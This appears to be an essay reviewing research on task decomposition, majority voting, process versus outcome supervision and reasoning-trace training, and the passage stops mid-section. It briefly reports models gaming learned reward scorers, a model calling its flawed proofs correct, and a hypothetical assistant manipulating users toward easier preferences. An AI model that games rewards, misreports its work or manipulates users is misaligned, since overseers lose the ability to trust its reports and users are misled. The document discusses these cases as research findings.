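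Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a way to find a good division by trial and error, and applies it to questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with the simplest procedure, such as giving the model the whole question at once, and compares its answers with answers known to be good. She then reads the recorded steps to find where a bad answer went wrong, splits that step into smaller ones or otherwise changes it, and tries again. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts rather than from dividing up difficult reasoning.

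Here a person decided how to divide the task into steps, and the model mostly carried them out. The developer also needed good answers to compare the model's answers with. She can get these from a careful reader when the question is about what a paper reports. If the question were about what a policy will do in thirty years, she could still inspect the steps, but she would not know which version of the procedure gave better answers.

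### How errors add up

Even a good division can fail if it has too many steps. If an argument depends on 200 steps all being right, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the argument will fail about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

Small steps are cheap to repeat, which offers a way out. If three people attempt each step independently and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong:

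3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The 200 steps then fail about 6% of the time, for three times as much work. Voting is much harder with a long piece of undivided work, because two people who write a 50-page analysis will never produce the same one.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea much further. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier research, advanced models of 2025 that were asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

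MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and called it separately for every move. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a description of the strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

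pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1% and a lead of three votes, this formula gives a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. A lead of four votes raises the chance to 99%. The lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, so the number of votes per step rises very slowly. GPT-4.1-mini made errors less than 1% of the time, and with a lead of three the system made every move correctly.

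The size of the steps mattered a great deal. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one, two attempts would rarely match exactly, and by the same formula, with a 1% error rate, the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much. This partly answers the worry about very long chains of reasoning, because the number of steps is not much of an obstacle when people can divide a task into steps that a model usually gets right.

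### When attempts share a mistake

Voting works only if different attempts make different mistakes. If one step in 500 misleads everyone in the same way, people will agree on the wrong answer to that step whether three of them vote or 300. If such steps account for a fifth of all errors, a majority vote of three still gets the earlier 200-step conclusion wrong more than a third of the time, instead of the 6% expected if all errors were independent.

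Meyerson and colleagues met this problem even in a puzzle where all the steps look much alike. A few positions were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. They noticed that very long or badly formatted answers often came from reasoning that had gone wrong. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded very long or badly formatted answers. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it noticeably reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

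On open-ended questions, most voters may make the same mistake. If only 40% of attempts at a step are right and the rest agree on the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 23%. Most of the reviewers who overrated a language model's research ideas probably shared a mistaken preference in this way. Asking more reviewers would have made the average rating more precise but would not have corrected that preference.

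### A task with a known procedure

The Towers of Hanoi differs from an open-ended question in ways that Meyerson and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution, since every call included a strategy that solves the puzzle. They also knew the correct move at each step, so they could measure the error rate in advance and work out how many votes they would need.

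Each move also has one right answer, so a program can count identical replies. But a person deciding what to ask next about iron supplements has many reasonable options. One attempt might ask about diet and another about the last blood test, and it would make little sense to treat these as competing votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide which answers mean the same thing. That would handle differences in wording, but two different good questions would still split the vote.

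The researchers did begin to test insight in a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers. They used some calls to propose ways to split up the multiplication, others to vote on the proposals, and others to solve the smallest parts. They describe the results as promising, but multiplication is also a task that people already know how to divide. Meyerson and colleagues say that how useful their approach is depends on whether there are important problems that nobody can divide, or whose division would take too much computation to find. Their experiment was not meant to show whether such problems exist, and Stuhlmüller's textbook problem is still a good candidate for one.

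They also argue that tiny steps would make AI safer, because a small model given one narrow task has little scope to cause harm and separate calls have little opportunity to collude. This is plausible for calls that carry out a plan. But a call that chooses the plan needs information about the plan's purpose, and its choice affects all the steps below it.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when cross-checking keeps errors from spreading through a network. The paper treats MAKER as an example of the same general design, although MAKER takes votes among random samples, whereas the theory assumes checks that follow fixed logical rules. The theory does not cover ordinary debate between language models, because debate messages are persuasive, express degrees of belief, and are sometimes confidently wrong. Answers to open-ended sub-questions are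 often like this too. They usually come with reasons, and if several attempts rely on the same bad reason, a vote among them will confirm it.

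## Does supervising each step work better than supervising the answer?

When voting can't expose a shared mistake, somebody has to judge the step itself. Researchers have mostly studied this on math problems. These are very different from questions about iron supplements, but anyone with an answer key can check the results, so researchers can measure whether supervising the steps produces more right answers than supervising the answers.

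### Three methods with one name

People use "process supervision" for methods that get their training signal from quite different places.

- **Step imitation:** a person writes the steps, and the model learns to predict them.
- **Step marking:** the model writes the steps, and a person judges each one.
- **Continuation scoring:** a program has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and counts how often the final answer is right.

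Continuation scoring rates a reasoning step by the share of continuations from it that end in the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75, whether or not a person would endorse it. Although each step gets its own score, this is still outcome supervision, because the score depends only on whether the final answers match the answer key.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of the difference. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12. Continuations from that step would almost always report 12, so the step would score close to 1, though anyone marking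 it would reject it. Conversely, a good step towards a very hard problem scores 0 if the model that finishes the solution can't solve the rest.

Continuation scoring also needs an answer to count towards. For a question about what a policy will do in thirty years, there is none.

### How a process reward model works

People can't mark every step that a model writes during training, so developers train another model, called a process reward model or step scorer, to predict the marks people would give. Researchers usually compare a step scorer with an answer scorer, which learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right.

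In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI asked people to label each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moves towards the solution. A neutral step is acceptable but makes no progress. Any other step is negative. For most of the data, people stopped labelling at the first negative step.

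The scorer reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then predicts the label. Training minimises

−Σₜ log q(yₜ | Q, s₁, …, sₜ)

where Q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, yₜ is the person's label for step t, and q is the probability that the scorer gives to that label. This is the same penalty as in step imitation, except that the model predicts a person's judgement of a step instead of the step itself.

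One problem in the study asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The table shows a correct solution and one with a mistake in the fourth step. The mistake and all the scores are invented for illustration.

| Correct solution | Score | Solution with a mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | The same | 0.99 |
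| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | The same | 0.98 |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 | The same | 0.98 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.10 |
| x = 14 | 0.98 | x = 7 | 0.50 |

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is right. This gives about 0.90 for the correct solution and 0.05 for the other. Taking the lowest step score instead gives 0.97 and 0.10. The choice made little difference in their tests, but multiplying penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a solution with five steps gets 0.90 and one with 20 steps gets 0.67. A thorough literature review could therefore score lower than a hasty one whose steps are no better, and a model trained on the product could raise its score by merging several steps into one.

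Developers can use these scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. Picking is much safer because the model that writes the solutions isn't trained on the scores, so it doesn't learn to exploit their flaws.

### Right answers and right reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. Using the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K, they measured answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

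The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected one by a vote on the final answer or by using a scorer.

| How the model learned | How they selected a solution | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Answer scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
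| Imitating people's solutions | Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Imitating people's steps barely reduced answer error, but it greatly reduced reasoning error. A developer who needs only right answers would probably prefer to reward answers, since a person then has to provide only a single number for each training problem instead of a written solution. On open-ended questions, though, people have only the reasoning to check, so reasoning error matters more.

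The reasoning figures are rough because each comes from 200 problems and raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough. The small difference between the step scorer and the answer scorer therefore means little.

More surprisingly, the answer scorer, which was trained only on whether final answers were right, agreed with people's step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer itself. They warn that the finding may not hold in domains other than math, where bad steps can more often lead to well-rated results.

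Their step scorer learned from only 9,856 labels. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. A version of GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The step scorer selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer scorer and 69.6% for a simple vote.

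The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. The answer scorer trained on about ten times as many solutions, but the step scorer's solutions were chosen to be instructive. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, with the large step scorer replacing the human markers. Training on step labels produced better scorers at every amount of data. With few step labels and many answer labels, the two methods performed about equally, which could explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in answer error.

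This result was encouraging for the 2018 proposal, but Lightman and colleagues used the step scorer only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Even the human labels depended on answer keys. Lightman and colleagues told their markers the correct final answer, and mostly showed them convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Uesato and colleagues gave their markers a complete reference solution. Neither experiment shows how well people would mark steps if nobody knew the answer.

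The step scorer also missed some mistakes that a careful person would catch. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The scorer accepted a solution that counted only five of the 30 possible pairs of moves, one for each colour, and so gave a probability of 1/6. The correct probability is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either one, which makes ten pairs.

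### Labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used continuation scoring to avoid the cost of human marking. A model finished each partial solution eight times, and a program compared the results with the known answer. This produced labels for about 440,000 solutions.

They considered labeling each step with the fraction of continuations that succeed, such as the 0.75 in the example, but mostly for convenience they trained on a simpler label, which counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds. With this label, a bad step that still leads to the right answer 10% of the time has a 34% chance of counting as good with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. On 160 steps that the researchers had marked by hand, the labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

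The method still worked well. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with a reward after each step. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward came from an answer scorer. Their automatic labels also worked better than OpenAI's human labels for choosing among solutions by the open models they used. They attribute this to having four times as much data and to OpenAI's labels describing a different model's mistakes.

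An example they present as a success also shows the kind of error such a scorer can miss. The first term of a sequence is 18, each term differs from the last by the same amount d, and the first six terms have the same sum as the first seven. The 13th term, which the problem asks for, is −18. The answer scorer selected a solution ending in −8. The step scorer gave that solution low scores and selected one ending in −18. But this second solution, as printed, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, when it should be 108 + 15d. The mistake cancels out later because the two sums differ only by the seventh term. The step scorer gave this step 0.85. It may simply have failed to detect the mistake, but its training also did little to make it give low scores to wrong steps that lead to the right answer.

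The success of automatic labels has made some researchers doubt that human marking is worth its cost. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues from such results that the statistical advantage of process supervision may be less fundamental than people thought. This conclusion is reasonable for problems with an answer key, but it doesn't carry over to problems without one, because the automatic labels come from the key.

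### Why DeepSeek abandoned step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, then dropped them and rewarded right answers instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human marking is too slow to scale up.
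- A model trained on a learned scorer will game it. Retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the training.

Steps are hardest to define when a model writes freely, because one sentence may contain the end of one calculation, a doubt about it and the start of the next. They are easier to define in Ought's workspaces, where the software records every sub-question and reply as a separate action.

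Judging steps is harder still on open-ended questions. A marker can check whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the line before, but two good reviewers may disagree about whether it was right to drop a trial from a review because its participants were older.

Models can game learned scorers of answers as well as learned scorers of steps. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better. But DeepSeek avoided learned answer scorers for math and code too, because it expected the model to game them. It needed neither kind of scorer there because fixed rules could check the answers. For writing and general questions it had no such rules, so it used examples prepared with human help and learned scorers of users' preferences. It applied the preference scores only in the last 400 rounds of training because it found that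 more could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's experience is therefore good evidence against step scores where a program can check the answer. Where no program can, the alternative is another learned scorer, which a model can also game.

DeepSeek adds that its failure with step scores does not show that they can't work. It found that they ranked finished answers well, but helped too little in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

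### Scorers that give reasons

Step scorers have also had trouble with unfamiliar problems. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing scorers typically failed in tests on math problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise a solution step by step.

Many newer scorers work more like those critics. A generative step verifier writes out its reasons before it labels a step, so the model being trained can learn what went wrong, and a person can check whether the objection makes sense. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies this to answering questions from retrieved documents. Its verifier judges whether each step is logical and whether the documents support it, which is close to what a reader of Ought's literature review would want to know. *PRO-Step* also notes that research on process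 reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

Researchers have begun to move beyond such problems. *BioPRM* (2026) checks biology laboratory protocols, judging each step and, separately, the whole protocol. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores notes written by language models about patients' visits. In one example, a note said a patient with neck strain would start on ibuprofen, an ice pack, a heat wrap and a neck brace. The scorer gave this step 0.0067 because the treatments were made up. The note also left out an MRI scan. Scoring the written steps could not reveal that omission, so the system scores completeness separately. Judges in Ought's film experiment had similarly overlooked missing evidence.

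Clinical notes have no single correct wording, but a doctor can check them against what happened during the visit, whereas a long-range forecast has no such record to check against. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, comes closer to a standard for open-ended reasoning. Its guidelines accept a step that leads in the wrong direction if it was logical to try. This judges the step by what was known at the time, which continuation scoring cannot do. However, the guidelines also reject any step that takes extensive effort to verify, and those are often the most important steps in open-ended questions.

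When AI agents act in the world, it is often unclear whether an individual action was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that scorers for such actions have to rely on eventual outcomes, which is continuation scoring again. Its method replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks whether each operation returns the right kind of result. The program is much harder to game, but it can only enforce rules that people can write as code.

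### Checking proofs without an answer key

The most impressive of these systems doesn't score individual steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number to check, and even when it does, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers observed that people can find faults in a proof without having seen a correct one, and trained a verifier to do the same.

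The verifier takes a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs by the same standard. If the verifier's report follows the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to rate whether the listed faults are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. On proofs held back for testing, the second checker's average rating of the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

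They then trained a model to write a proof together with an assessment of it. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward and the quality of the assessment for 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

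As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each proof many times, then ran further checks on any faults it reported. They counted a proof as correct if these checks confirmed no faults. This process entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that it agreed well with experts.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it first wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs.

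This is strong evidence that developers can train a model on judgements of reasoning without an answer key and without reward hacking ruining the training. It supports judging reasoning in general more than it supports judging each step separately, since the verifier can look at how the whole argument fits together. But the method assumes that a proof is probably sound if repeated searches find nothing wrong. This assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, and 64 checks by one model may all miss the same fault. Mathematicians also largely agree on what makes a proof valid. Reviewers of research proposals agree much less, so their scores would give a verifier a much weaker standard to learn.

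### Where to spend human effort

Marking steps takes a lot of skilled people's time, and some critics think that time should go into specifying outcomes better. A system's failures may be easier to predict if we know what result it was trained to produce, and in what setting, than if we have to understand thousands of parts that each look sensible. Developers can also search automatically for situations where the system fails, and then correct the training.

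This objection is strong when results are easy to measure. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip, where a program can measure power use and area, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. They generally recommend supervising outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and supervising the process otherwise.

If a model forecasts how a policy will turn out in thirty years, the outcome won't be known in time to train on it. Developers could write better instructions for judging the forecast, but the judges would still be guessing how good it is from how it reads. But they can check some things in the reasoning steps today, such as whether a cited study exists and whether it covered a similar policy.

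Better measures also fix only the problems that people notice. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that is trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction and gradually steers them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. This steering seems hard to measure. Judging each action by itself, as in MONA, removes the incentive to steer users.

Uesato and colleagues expect the choice between supervising steps and supervising answers to matter more outside math. A bad step in a math problem usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages good steps. Elsewhere, a bad step such as manipulating the user can improve the answer's rating. The math experiments may therefore understate the benefit of supervising steps on open-ended questions. They probably also overstate how well people could supervise those steps, because the markers knew the right answers and could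 rely on the rules of algebra.

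## Do models reason better from human examples or from their own trial and error?

In 2022 Ought thought it was "up in the air" whether the most powerful AI systems would learn mainly from supervision of their reasoning steps or mainly from results. Most software at the time used little machine learning, and only for small, fairly understandable steps such as ranking search results, so in that sense the step-based approach was ahead. But Ought also saw reasons to expect training on results to prevail. OpenAI and DeepMind had better tools for it than for collecting feedback on steps, and Ought thought their researchers tended to favour it even where it worked worse. Ought hoped impressive successes with step feedback would change their minds.

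Ought also described how a process-based system might remain process-based. One part of the system might propose tuning all the parts together to improve overall results, and another part would reject this because the parts would no longer make sense on their own. A commenter asked why the system's operators would build in such a rule despite strong pressure to improve results. The commenter thought separate parts were more likely to survive if they saved money. For example, a company building a robotic arm could reuse a general vision network instead of training a whole new system.

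Ought's hopes got some support from Lightman and colleagues' work on step scorers, which OpenAI announced in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. But the models that later made the biggest advances in reasoning learned largely by trial and error.

### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME exams for top American high-school math students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%.

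OpenAI says this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, try a new approach when the current one fails, and break tricky steps into simpler ones. Breaking up steps is a form of decomposition, which Ought had planned to teach with human demonstrations.

OpenAI did not explain how it scored o1's attempts or whether people wrote any of the reasoning that o1 started from. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* guessed that OpenAI paid skilled annotators to write out complex reasoning, probably in several versions for each problem, and also scored individual steps. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* guessed instead that much of the scoring was automatic and relied on questions with known answers, which would explain why o1 improved so much at math and code but not at subjective tasks such as creative writing. If Interconnects was right, process supervision contributed a good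 deal to o1's success, so that success did not settle Ought's question.

OpenAI also wrote that it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users, because it wanted to read it for signs of problems such as manipulation. This raises a concern about step approval, which trains a model on people's opinions of its steps.

### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek revealed much more about how it trained R1. The *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), argues that human reasoning traces are slow to write and pass on human biases when used for training. It also argues that a model which replicates human thinking is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and cannot discover better ways of reasoning that are unlike ours.

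They therefore trained a model called R1-Zero without any examples of how to reason, beyond what the underlying language model had learned from ordinary text. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program checked whether each attempt reached the right answer and followed the required format, but not whether its reasoning was sound.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

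Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r₁₆) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Aᵢ is therefore about 1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Each Aᵢ applies to the whole attempt, so training also strengthens any bad steps that happened to lead to a right answer.

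If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. This kind of trial and error works only if the model already gets some questions right.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write more, check its work and explore alternatives, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" more often. This stage of training included no examples of this behaviour. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was much weaker at writing and general questions.

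For math, this result counted strongly against Ought's hopes. A developer with enough problems, known answers and computing power could train an excellent model without paying anyone to record or grade reasoning steps.

### What happened when DeepSeek added readable examples

To make a more useful model, DeepSeek went back to the same base model and trained it on thousands of examples of "conversational, human-aligned" thinking. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on examples. The table shows how the versions scored on the AIME, IF-Eval (which tests whether a model follows instructions), and AlpacaEval 2.0 (which estimates whether users would prefer a model's answers).

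| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Dev2 plus examples of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

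Guo and colleagues attribute the fall from 77.9 to 59.0 to the small number of examples. But R1-Zero had also gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while Dev1 had not yet had any. After its first stage of reinforcement learning, the new model recovered 15 of the 19 points. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a human style of reasoning from the effects of having few examples and no reinforcement learning.

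Dev1 was not worse at everything, either. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 57.5 and R1-Zero scored 50.0.

The finished model's scores are somewhat better evidence for a cap. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese math olympiad (78.8 to 88.1) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 to 75.8). But by then DeepSeek had also trained R1 to write well and avoid harmful answers, and had rewarded it for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this language reward slightly lowered performance when DeepSeek tested it separately.

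DeepSeek also never trained a comparable model on a large collection of human-written reasoning. "Human-aligned" describes the style of its examples, which people may not have written. The results show that a model can perform strongly in math without a large collection of human-written reasoning, but they do not show that training on one would limit the model.

### R1-Zero still learned from people

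R1-Zero started from a language model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include machine-written text, although some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore did not learn to reason from nothing, as the "Zero" in its name may suggest it did. MuZero came closer, since it learned Go and chess without any human games.

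This text included a great deal of math and code, and so a lot of written reasoning, presumably most of it by people. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. The model could solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began.

Training on human examples and training by trial and error both begin with an enormous amount of human writing. The choice is whether developers then add more human reasoning, chosen or written for the purpose, or let the model practise.

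### The same problems with different teachers

A fairer test would be to train copies of one model on the same kinds of problems, with solutions from different sources. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this with small open models in *Shape of Thought*. They used the math collections MATH and GSM8K, and MBPP, a set of about 1,000 simple programming problems. All three include solutions written by people.

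For the alternative, the researchers had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, write 64 solutions to each problem. They built one training set from solutions with correct final answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. They also had the larger model paraphrase some of the human solutions, instructing it to keep them correct and add no new details. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model got right after training.

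| Model and test | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answers | Model solutions, wrong answers | Paraphrased human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
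| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |

Training on the human solutions gave the worst results in every row, even worse than training on solutions that reached the wrong answer. On MATH, it helped the smallest Gemma model very little. The model scored 17% after training, but it also scored 17% without training when its prompt included four worked examples.

A solution with a wrong answer can still be useful because most of its steps may be sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor problems. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with right answers. A program that keeps only solutions with right answers therefore discards some good reasoning and keeps some flawed reasoning.

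The experiment has limits. The figures are the best score each model reached during training, and some differences are small. A two-point gap on the MATH test is ten problems. Qwen gained little from any of the training sets on MATH and GSM8K, where it was already strong. Chandra and colleagues tested no models with more than nine billion parameters and, unlike DeepSeek, did not follow the training with reinforcement learning.

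### Worse reasoning or unfamiliar text?

Human solutions may have done so badly because human reasoning is worse, or because it is written in a way that is hard for a particular model to learn from. Chandra and colleagues favour the second explanation.

They support it by measuring how well the small Gemma model could predict each kind of solution at the start of training. The average penalty per token (the same −log p as in step imitation) was 0.86 for the human solutions and 0.57 for the larger model's, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%. When text is very unlike what a model would write, much of the training may go into changing the model's style.

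The paraphrases are the best evidence that the human reasoning was not the main problem, because they change the wording and are supposed to keep the reasoning. In four of the five cases, paraphrasing the human solutions closed half to nearly all of the gap between them and model solutions with right answers. With the larger Gemma model, the paraphrased human solutions worked best of all.

But similarity cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also had the larger model write thoroughly bad solutions, with invented formulas and false claims. The small Gemma model could predict these about as well as good ones, but training only on them lowered its score from 12% to 8%. When a quarter of the training solutions were bad and the rest were good, it scored 18%, about the same as with human solutions.

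Countdown, a number puzzle much like the Game of 24, gave a similar result. The same larger model wrote all the training solutions, but small models trained on solutions with right answers solved 34% to 38% of puzzles, while those trained on solutions with wrong answers solved 16% to 21%, so sound reasoning still matters even when its style is familiar.

It is also unclear why paraphrasing helped. By perplexity, another measure of predictability, the paraphrases were only about 3% closer to the model's own writing than the originals were. Either a small change in style matters a great deal, or paraphrasing helped in some other way, perhaps by making the explanations clearer.

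Comparisons from 2026 mostly test one model's traces against another's, without human-written examples. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on 1,000 traces, written either by the model itself or by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Trained on its own traces, the model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT25, another math contest. Trained on R1's traces, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%. Each test has only 30 problems, so the differences amount to two problems on the AIME and eight on HMMT25. Fan and colleagues were also trying to make the model write less, and both versions did worse on the AIME than the original model, which had scored 73.3%. Still, the model scored lower with the stronger model's traces than with its own, which is hard to explain if only the quality of the reasoning matters.

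*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) reports a contrary result from training a small Qwen model to stop asserting causal links that did not exist. Reasoning traces chosen because the model could easily predict them helped less than longer traces from a different family of models. The length of the traces seemed to matter more than how familiar their style was to the model.

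### Solutions are not records of thinking

Length suggests a third explanation, that the human solutions in these experiments don't record people's thinking. This matters a great deal for the 2018 proposal. Someone who writes a solution to a math problem normally works it out first, then writes down only the steps that succeeded. *REL* (2024) argues that existing training data consist mainly of problems and solutions, without the process of working them out, and that this is why older models answered like textbooks. DeepSeek similarly complains that human answers often leave out reflection and checking.

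Chandra and colleagues may have tested how well models learn from people's finished explanations, whereas Ought wanted to record the work itself, including the sub-questions and the search for an approach. Nobody has run the same comparison with a large set of such records, partly because they hardly exist. MIRI tried to pay for a large set and gave up, and the recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24 are short and cover a very simple task.

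Developers now have little reason to fill this gap. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a common approach in which a large reasoning model writes the traces and smaller models learn from them. Well-known training sets such as s1K and OpenThoughts were built this way. They are cheap to extend and already include the hesitation and checking that textbook solutions lack.

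### Traces that teach well but read badly

The proposal also requires steps that people can follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tests whether the traces that are best for training are also the easiest to understand. In its task, CoTemp QA, a model gets a list of dated facts and must say what else was true at the same time as a given event.

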